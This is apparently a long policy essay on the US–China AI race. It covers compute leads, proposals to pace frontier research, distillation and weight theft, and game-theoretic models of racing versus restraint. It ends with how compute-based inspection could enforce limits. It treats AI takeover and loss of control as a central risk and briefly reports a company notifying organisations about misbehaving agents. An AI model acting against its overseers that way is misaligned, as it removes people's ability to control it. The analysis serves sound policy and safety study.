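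Alexander started from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he thought was worth one to two years. A 2 percent cost would reduce that advantage to about 9.8-fold, which by his conversion of compute into time is a loss of three to six days. Even if the cost were 10 percent, five times his estimate, the United States would lose between two weeks and a month. He thought that selling China advanced chips would shrink the lead far more, since it could cut the compute advantage to about two to one.

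The calculation works for rules that cost money but not for rules that make companies wait. If a regulator takes two months to approve a model, the delay is two months however small the fee. The effect on a company's lead depends largely on whether the rule delays research or only release. A company that cannot release a model can usually continue doing research with it, so it may keep its research lead even if it loses customers.

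### The price of pacing

Pacing would reduce the US lead more than Alexander's rules would, because its purpose is to slow capabilities research. Parrack has in mind measures like a cap on the compute used for frontier research, with companies free to keep deploying AI. He takes the safety case as given and asks only whether the United States can slow down without losing too much of its advantage. He thinks it probably can, because its real advantage is its compute, not the few months by which its models lead.

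The national ratio of nine to one overstates any single company's advantage, since several American developers share the compute. Parrack puts a leading American developer's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that this advantage may make research about 1.9 times as fast, if both sides' models are equally capable.

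These two figures fit a simple rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. The table below applies that rule to a developer that starts six months ahead and shows its lead in months of work at the Chinese developer's pace.

| Share of its research compute the US developer keeps using | Research speed (Chinese developer = 1) | Lead after one year |
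|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | 16 months |
| 57% | 1.4 | 11 months |
| 29% | 1.0 | 6 months |
| 15% | 0.7 | just under 3 months |
| 7% | 0.5 | none |
| 0% | 0 | China is 6 months ahead |

The third row matters most. If Parrack is right, an American developer could move 71 percent of its research compute to safety, security or serving customers and stay six months ahead indefinitely. If it stopped capabilities research altogether, it would lose that lead in six months.

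The same calculation applies to a real proposal, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), to cap capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute. The company in their example spends 64 percent on that research, so it would keep a little under a quarter of that compute. Under the square-root rule, it would then work at about nine-tenths of the Chinese developer's speed and lose roughly one month of its lead each year. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion of AI capabilities by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up something more durable.

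Parrack also argues that developing AI at full speed has itself caused delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these problems. But the delays mainly affected one company while its American rivals carried on, so they are weak evidence about the country's overall speed.

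### Weak points in the estimate

Parrack's figure does not fit the recent past very well. If American developers did research 1.9 times as fast, their lead should have grown by almost eleven months a year. But Epoch AI puts the average lead over more than three years at only seven months, and Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap in scores shrank in the first half of 2026. Parrack can reply that the past is a poor guide because compute buys more research speed now that AI systems do much of the research themselves. The more likely explanation for the small lead is that Chinese developers have not had to rediscover everything.

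Another weakness is that China might pool its compute. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and the largest American developer has two of those nine. If the Chinese government put all of China's compute into one project, the American developer's advantage would be two to one rather than 3.5 to one, and its research would be about 1.4 times as fast. It would need half its compute to match China. A pooled American project would restore the nine-to-one ratio, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever ran it.

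Parrack's deployment figures also need some adjustment. He calculates that if China spent half its compute on research and one American developer matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI workers. If four American developers each matched it, the ratio would be 14 to one. Efficiency makes a bigger difference. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that Chinese developers have closed part of the gap by being more efficient. If their models did the same work with a third of the compute, a nine-to-one US advantage in AI workers would shrink to three to one. In 2025, however, Alexander saw no evidence that Chinese models were more efficient.

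The lead over China also doesn't help an American company that would fall behind its American rivals if it slowed down alone. OpenAI's and Google's best models both scored 62 on the index where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, so none of these companies could give up six months alone without losing its place. To use the national lead for safety, they would have to slow down together, which probably requires a law or an agreement between them.

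### Copying and theft

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and says it gives them near-frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Osmonbekov reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts told her that distillation was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from the measures it proposes, but OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint.

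Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a model, would be worse because it could wipe out the whole lead overnight. Parrack calls an unprotected lead "functionally illusory" and cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that frontier developers are not on track to keep out a determined state.

Copying can be a reason to slow down, though people usually present it as a reason not to. A follower can copy its way only as far as the frontier. If Chinese progress depended entirely on copying, China would trail the United States by about the same number of months however fast the United States moved, and a slower American frontier would mean slower Chinese progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an advantage of domestic pacing, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

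We should therefore estimate how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part obtained from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Slowing down would shrink the lead a little if the American part is large, and a lot if the homegrown part is. The dangerous case is a mixture, in which China copies its way to the frontier and then has enough talent and chips to go past it. Better security would help in every case, and Parrack thinks gaining time for it is one of the main reasons to pace development.

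### Electric power and lost leads

China can build power plants and grid connections quickly. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls energy China's "expanding edge" in AI, and Anthropic also lists abundant, cheap energy among China's strengths. For now, American companies have chips but struggle to find power, and Chinese companies have the opposite problem. Cheap electricity lets China run large numbers of older, less efficient chips, but it still has to obtain them. If it learns to make good chips at scale, its advantage in power will matter much more, and a slowdown that lasted into that period would be riskier than one today.

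The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, opposes slowing down at any time. He writes that the United States could always catch up in missiles during the Cold War by building more, but that a country that falls behind in AI may never recover, because better AI builds better AI. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, who says that "we cannot slow down".

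The compounding effect Thiessen describes is real, but it helps whichever country is ahead. If leads compound, the United States should be pulling away from China now, and has some room to slow down before China overtakes it. Thiessen's argument is strongest against a complete freeze or a slowdown that begins when the two countries are level. It is much weaker against a slowdown by a country that has a lead and several times the compute, and that slows only to its rival's speed.

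Chinese commentators do not seem to regard American restraint as a concession to China. Experts interviewed for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, described both the calls to slow down and the calls to press on as ways of containing China.

### The entente plan

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies use a lead in AI to set terms for everyone else. A coalition, which he called an entente, would secure its supply of chips, expand quickly and deny chips to adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would become isolated and would eventually do better to accept the terms than to compete.

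Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case the same year in *Situational Awareness*, with more emphasis on the state. He expected the US government to eventually run a superintelligence project with its allies, and later to offer other countries peaceful uses of AI in return for not building their own. He also argued for speed on safety grounds, because a country with a lead of a year or two over China could stop to work on alignment, while one only two months ahead would not have time.

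In *2028*, the most recent version of this thinking, Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and that stricter chip controls and action against distillation could widen the lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. Most of that gain would come from slowing China rather than speeding up the United States, so it is compatible with pacing. Anthropic expects a large lead to give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules, and thinks China is most likely to cooperate on safety when it is well behind. A close race would instead push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate.

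The plan has to turn a lead into an agreement, and it is unclear why China would sign. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that limits both sides. A coalition that openly seeks military superiority also gives its rivals a reason to hurry, or to attack before it succeeds. The entente's leaders also have to stop racing at some point and use the lead to work on safety. There will always be a case for a slightly larger lead, and none of the plan's advocates has set a date for stopping.

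### What would winning mean?

A country gains power over another from a better model only when it puts the model to use. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too, and China is strong in several of them.

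The quickest route to an advantage is probably through software. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find weaknesses in programs and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A country that had such a model first could break into its rival's infrastructure or repair its own. This advantage fades as the rival gets a similar model and fixes its systems. A lasting advantage would require more, such as automated research that produced new weapons faster than the rival could copy them, and factories to build them. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a losing state with working nuclear missiles can still refuse terms.

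A six-month lead might bring little more than six months of advantage if AI progress levels off, but it could be decisive if progress leads quickly to superintelligence. People who expect the second outcome have the most reason to worry about China. They also have the most reason to worry about loss of control, since a superintelligence that could overpower China could presumably overpower its owner.

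Lasting authoritarian power is a separate danger that does not require conquest. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Anthropic argues that AI could remove this dependence by automating surveillance and repression. A regime that doesn't need human enforcers might survive crises that brought down earlier ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me". He named AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments. A company or government able to dictate terms to China could probably dictate them at home too, so an American victory would carry some of the same danger.

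How much extinction risk is it worth accepting to avoid a Chinese victory? Suppose, with invented figures, that a slowdown raises the chance of such a victory by 10 percentage points. Suppose that a Chinese victory is 20 percentage points more likely than an American one to end in permanent, worldwide tyranny, and that this would be half as bad as extinction. The added danger from slowing down is then

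0.10 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or the equivalent of one percentage point of extinction risk. A slowdown that lowered the chance of extinction by two points would be worth it. For somebody who thinks that a Chinese victory would certainly be permanent, that an American one would be harmless, and that tyranny is as bad as extinction, the same slowdown would have to lower it by more than ten.

The calculation leaves out harms that are serious but not permanent, such as the loss of Taiwan or decades of repression in countries that are now free. Including them would increase the estimated harm from slowing down. But people can recover from a bad government, even after a long time, and Chinese rule might change as Soviet rule did. To justify racing at a high risk of extinction, an advocate has to show that AI would make such a recovery nearly impossible.

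## Is racing rational if both sides fear the result?

A government that fears extinction from AI may still race because it expects its rival to race. If it would race even when it expected the rival to hold back, only outside pressure can stop it. But if it would then hold back too, it may need little more than good evidence about what the rival is doing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each case.

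### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who argue for racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents this view with the payoffs below. Each cell lists country A's payoff first and country B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if it expects the other side to keep its own.

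The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag if they all work together, but who will each go after a rabbit if they doubt the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI is more like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now gets 5 by holding back and only 3 by racing. If B races, A still does better by racing. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each needs some confidence that the other will hold back before it does so itself, so several writers call this a trust dilemma.

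*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons to illustrate both games. Building them resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that has the bomb can coerce one that doesn't. Using them is closer to a stag hunt when both sides can retaliate. Neither wants to start a nuclear war, but a country sure that an attack is coming would rather strike first and destroy some of the enemy's missiles.

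In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to include penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, while in a stag hunt it mainly has to let each side see that the other is complying. The section "How far could a limit on AI development be enforced?" covers this kind of verification.

### Carlsmith's two countries

Carlsmith gives an example in which you lead one of two countries that could build superintelligence. If you build it first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world order. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival shapes the world order. If neither of you rushes, the risk falls to 10 percent and the result is some kind of shared order.

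What you should do depends on how much you value each outcome. Suppose your own order is worth 1, your rival's *v*, the shared one *m*, and extinction 0.

If your rival holds back, rushing gives you a 50 percent chance of your own order, for an expected value of 0.5. Holding back gives you an expected value of 0.9*m*, so it is the better choice if *m* is more than about 0.56.

If your rival rushes and you hold back, you get 0.4*v*. If you both rush and are equally likely to win, you get

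0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4*v* = 0.25 + 0.2*v*.

This is more than 0.4*v* for anyone who prefers their own order to the rival's. With *v* at 0.8 and *m* at 0.9, your payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.41 |

If your rival's values mirror yours, this is a stag hunt, and holding back requires little trust. It gains you 0.31 if the rival also holds back and loses you 0.09 if the rival races, so it is the better choice as long as you think the rival is at least 23 percent likely to hold back.

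The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if you dislike your rival's order intensely. If the shared order is worth the average of the other two and *v* is above 0.11, holding back is the right response to a rival who holds back. A leader would want to rush when the rival wasn't rushing only if they thought living under the rival was almost as bad as extinction. Some advocates of racing seem to think this, at least if the rival's rule would be permanent.

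Racing together is probably more dangerous than one country racing alone, because each country has less time for safety work when the other is close behind. The calculation so far has not included this added danger. With *v* at 0.8, dropping out is better only if racing together cuts the chance of survival by more than about 22 percent. Your own chance of building superintelligence safely would have to fall from 50 percent to below 39, and your rival's from 40 percent to below 31.

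Racing together could also be worse because, as Carlsmith notes, the two countries' alignment efforts might fail independently of each other. If both countries built superintelligence and either system could destroy humanity, both efforts would have to succeed. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, so rushing could not be worth more than 0.2 to you even if your order always prevailed. Letting the rival go ahead alone would be worth 0.32. Holding back would then be your better choice whatever the rival did, and mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium. Most of the models below instead assume that the first superintelligence would stop any other from being built, so only the winner's alignment matters.

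Each country can believe that it is the safer developer, with a 50 percent risk to its rival's 60, but at most one of them is right. Katja Grace, writing in TIME in 2023, compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully. If a country is actually the more dangerous developer, with a 60 percent risk to its rival's 50, it should let the rival win if it values the rival's order at more than 0.8.

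### How likely does catastrophe have to be?

The LessWrong post gives a simple formula for when the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence destroys humanity, *W* the gain from winning safely, and *D* the loss from extinction, both measured against a world in which nobody builds one. A country that builds alone can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. This is less than zero, the value of not building, when

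*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If extinction is as bad as winning is good, a deal to stop racing is in everyone's interest only if the risk of extinction exceeds 50 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent if extinction is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so by their estimates a deal could be in everyone's interest.

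The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because a country can't lose to a rival that holds back. But the worse losing would be, the more trust a deal needs. With *W* at 1, *D* at 9 and a 20 percent risk, a country should hold back if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will too, assuming that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is three times as bad, it has to be 62 percent sure. Warnings about a Chinese victory therefore make restraint harder to agree on, but they don't make it irrational.

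Commenters on the post raised a good objection that *W* may be very large. An ageing leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying and living more or less indefinitely. A utilitarian might count towards *W* everything a civilisation could do with the resources of other galaxies. The formula also treats not building as permanent and free of risk, whereas Carlsmith allows a 10 percent risk even when both countries go slowly.

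### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, gives teams no option to stop and models how much safety each one gives up. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

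Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster, because it would lose if it were any more careful. A smaller lead leaves less room for safety, and when the teams are level, safety falls to zero.

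The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from their formulas.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that doesn't know how it compares gains little on average by cutting corners on safety, but one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a much better reason to take the risk. Less enmity between teams reduces the danger, and in most cases so does having fewer teams.

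This apparent reason for keeping AI progress secret depends on the teams choosing their safety level once and for all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which two firms can change speed at any time. A firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Unless the risk is high, the firms can sustain pacing only if neither can hide its progress for long. Letting firms change speed is more realistic for AI, since companies and governments constantly adjust to each other's progress.

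In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, there is a risk at every moment of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β*. If *λ* is the effective rate of disaster when both race, there are three possibilities:

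- When *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race.
- When *λ* is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- When *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The lower limit is the growth in profits that the firms give up if they slow down together. The upper limit is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is larger because its rival doesn't slow down too. The limits are 0.5 and 1 when *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5. The range between the limits, where the outcome depends on expectations, is wider when rivals do each other more harm.

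When one firm is ahead, pacing means that the leader slows down until the follower catches up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. But if safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. Faster safety research therefore makes AI safer and also makes firms more willing to slow down. These firms care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

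### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the main assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

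If superintelligence really would let one state overpower the rest, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The leader could avoid this only in three ways:

- The rival might not realise what is at stake, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it.
- The leader might keep the project secret, but it would need huge data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
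- The rival might expect to win, but then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

The conditions that make a decisive advantage plausible also increase the danger of losing control of AI. If capabilities rose gradually, other states would see the advantage coming and could keep up or interfere. The advantage is therefore most plausible if capabilities jump suddenly, which would also leave researchers the least time to develop new methods of control. Katzke and Futerman add that even a superintelligence under control would threaten democracy in the winning country.

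This is a strong reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive advantage. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large but ordinary military advantages.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a state concerned only with its own survival may still choose to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which the United States considers as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, because a 10 percent risk is lower than a 20 percent risk. But this treats the 20 percent as fixed. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

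Their own payoff table gives each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (this follows their text, since the table lists the last two figures in an unusual order). On these numbers, a state should cooperate if it is more than 11 percent sure that the other will, so they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. This threshold depends heavily on the 10. If mutual cooperation were worth 3, a state would have to be more than 50 percent sure.

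Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show more clearly which assumptions matter. They start from the prisoner's dilemma at the beginning of this section and change one payoff at a time:

| Change | Reason | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| Both racing falls from 2 to 1 | A race adds risks of war, misuse and loss of control | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing alone falls from 4 to 3 | Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | Racing and holding back are equally good if the other side holds back |
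| Both holding back rises from 3 to 5 | Cooperation brings benefits of its own | Stag hunt |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides already do badly if both race. Making that outcome worse gives neither side a reason to stop unless it becomes worse than holding back while the other side races. Otherwise, a case for restraint has to show that racing alone is less attractive than the dilemma assumes, or that mutual restraint is more attractive.

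For the first of these, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that military dominance might require a very large lead. An AI many generations ahead of a rival's might be decisive even if a lead of one generation is not, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres before the gap gets that wide. They could also have lowered the payoff from racing alone to reflect the risk to the racer itself. They argue that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one arrives, which is true whether or not anyone else is racing.

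### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage over the loser, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
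- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is relative to the value of winning safely, which is 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

Each state either races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. The 15 percent is based on surveys of researchers, 38 to 51 percent of whom saw at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

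The results fall into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. Trust is a stag hunt, in which both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. In Subversion, the leader is frightened enough, and far enough ahead, to pause even though the laggard is racing. The laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty. In the last column, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

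| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 4 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

We can place Carlsmith's example in this table. With *v* at 0.8, losing to the rival is 0.2 worse than winning, and extinction is a further 0.8 worse, which is four times as much, so *C* is 4. Two evenly matched states with these values could either race or pause, but if one had a clear lead, both would pause. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard, no longer afraid of losing to a reckless rival, would find racing too risky. On this model, a large American lead would make mutual restraint easier to reach.

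The word "pause" is misleading, though, because a state that pauses in the model still develops AI, only more carefully and somewhat more slowly, and can still win. In the table's Subversion case, the leader still builds superintelligence first 62 percent of the time and does so safely, while the laggard wins 38 percent of the time. The risk of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. We can learn little from the model about a real moratorium, under which nobody would build superintelligence.

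The 15 percent figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, because the model assumes that a state goes faster the more safety it gives up. If the risk from racing were 30 percent, evenly matched states could sustain a mutual pause at a *C* of only 0.6 instead of 1.6. But a state would pause against a racing rival only if *C* were above 21 instead of 8.9, because the rival's extra speed would make pausing nearly hopeless. So a more dangerous technology makes states more likely to agree to pause, but also more likely to race out of fear that the other will. Safety work may slow development much less than the model assumes, or may even save time by preventing accidents.

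Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are assigning a higher value to *C*. They cite open letters, polls and the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks. This shows that governments were paying more attention, but they gave up very little by signing a declaration. A better sign that a government put a high value on *C* would be a decision to slow down that required a significant sacrifice.

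### When the race has already started

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes the idea that a big enough danger will make rivals stop. In his model, a catastrophe has probability *p* and does damage *D* to both sides, whoever deploys the technology first. The winner's expected payoff is the prize minus *pD* and the loser's is −*pD*, so the difference between them is just the prize. Increasing *D* makes both worse off without giving either a reason to wait. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy AI even though they expect to be worse off, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

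The cancellation applies only if somebody will deploy the technology anyway, at about the same risk. In Carlsmith's example, it nearly applies when the rival rushes, since the risk is then 50 or 60 percent whatever the other country does. It does not apply when the rival holds back, because rushing then raises the risk from 10 percent to 50.

This also explains why Tan disagrees with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. As Tan describes their model, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. But the states in that model decide before the race starts, whereas those in Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, finds that risks which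 build up over a series of games could create the conditions for cooperation.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a race can stop once it has begun. Tan thinks that even a serious AI disaster would not deter anyone, because the prize would still be there. That seems too pessimistic. If a disaster frightened both governments, and each knew the other was frightened, each would have a reason to expect the other to show restraint. In a stag hunt, that expectation can be enough for both to hold back.

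Carlsmith warns that a country may cause its rival to race by announcing that the rival will obviously do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race, so they take no position on how to respond to one that is. Governments have been wrong before about whether a rival would race, as "How did earlier limits on dangerous research hold up?" describes.

At least some AI company leaders talk as though they are in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would also pause, and Amodei agreed. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would want to keep going even if their competitors paused. But a preference is easy to express when nobody can test it, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

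### A rival who sees no danger

Most of these models assume that both sides see the same risk. Carlsmith thinks the situation could be worse than a prisoner's dilemma if one of them doesn't. Suppose both sides have the preferences in his example, valuing their own order at 1, the other's at 0.8 and a shared one at 0.9, but your rival believes that superintelligence is perfectly safe. It will rush whatever you do, because it expects 1 rather than 0.9 if you hold back, and 0.9 rather than 0.8 if you rush. It also expects 0.9 whether you both rush or both hold back, so it sees no gain in a deal, and if it is at all impatient for the benefits of AI, it will prefer the race.

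Evidence about the danger might change this rival's mind, though inspections and assurances won't. If it believed that going slowly was safe and that rushing carried more than a 10 percent risk, it would prefer mutual restraint to rushing alone. The LessWrong post mentions that Xi Jinping has referred to loss-of-control risks in a speech, so China's leadership has at least heard the argument. The most dangerous rival is one that believes superintelligence would be powerful but not dangerous. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible is less of a problem, because it won't sacrifice much to build one first.

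Such a rival is more likely when there are many players. In Carlsmith's example, you should hold back if you are at least 23 percent sure that your only rival will too. If you had five rivals and any one of them could spoil the result by rushing, you would need to be about 74 percent sure of each, assuming they decided independently. The players can also change, because a government that accepts that the risk is real can lose power to one that doesn't. Roussel and colleagues point out that a state is a collection of people with their own contests to win, and that an American president has to think about the next election.

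Firms may race even if none of them is reckless, as long as they suspect that a rival might be. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop if the other did, but neither is sure whether the other is a type that never stops. When trust is low, they always race until disaster strikes. When it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, they are very unlikely to race forever.

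Better monitoring does not always help these firms. If a firm can find out quickly that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the possibility of stopping early. A larger improvement restores that possibility, because a firm that stops can then count on its rival to notice and follow almost immediately.

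## How far could a limit on AI development be enforced?

How far two governments trust each other to hold back depends partly on what each could find out about the other. A limit that fails after three years still gives safety researchers that time to work. So it is more useful to ask how long a limit could stop anyone from building dangerous systems, and who would get around it first, than to ask simply whether it is enforceable, as people often do.

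How long a limit could last depends largely on which countries it covers. A limit on the United States alone would last only about as long as its six-month lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if China stopped too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. To last longer, a limit has to cover other countries and detect cheating in the United States and China.

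A limit is easier to enforce against private companies than against states. Governments already outlaw some research, such as work on chemical and biological weapons, and Carlsmith thinks a government that seriously tries to enforce such a law within its own borders usually deters most people. Enforcement is hard when a state signs an agreement and then runs a secret project.

### Why compute is the handle

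Compute is easier to control than knowledge because it is physical and comes from very few suppliers, as CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) points out. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production. Nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips at present, because the process is too large and complex. But China makes some AI chips of its own, and inspectors could count those only if its government let them in.

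Training a frontier model also takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), but running the finished model takes only a handful. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. A limit therefore has to stop dangerous models from being trained.

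### What inspectors could find

The table lists the main ways of checking for violations. Sizes are in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment at sites with 10,000 or more H100s | Smaller sites, and large ones in disguise |
| Electricity records | Heavy loads that run day and night | Chips that share a meter with a factory |
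| Sales and ownership records | Who bought most of the world's chips | Smuggled chips |
| Sensors and network taps in a data centre | Whether its chips are training a model | Data centres nobody has declared |
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip has done | Tampering by the manufacturer |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Small teams that are loyal or afraid |
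| National intelligence | Violations in states that refuse inspection | Hard to know in advance |

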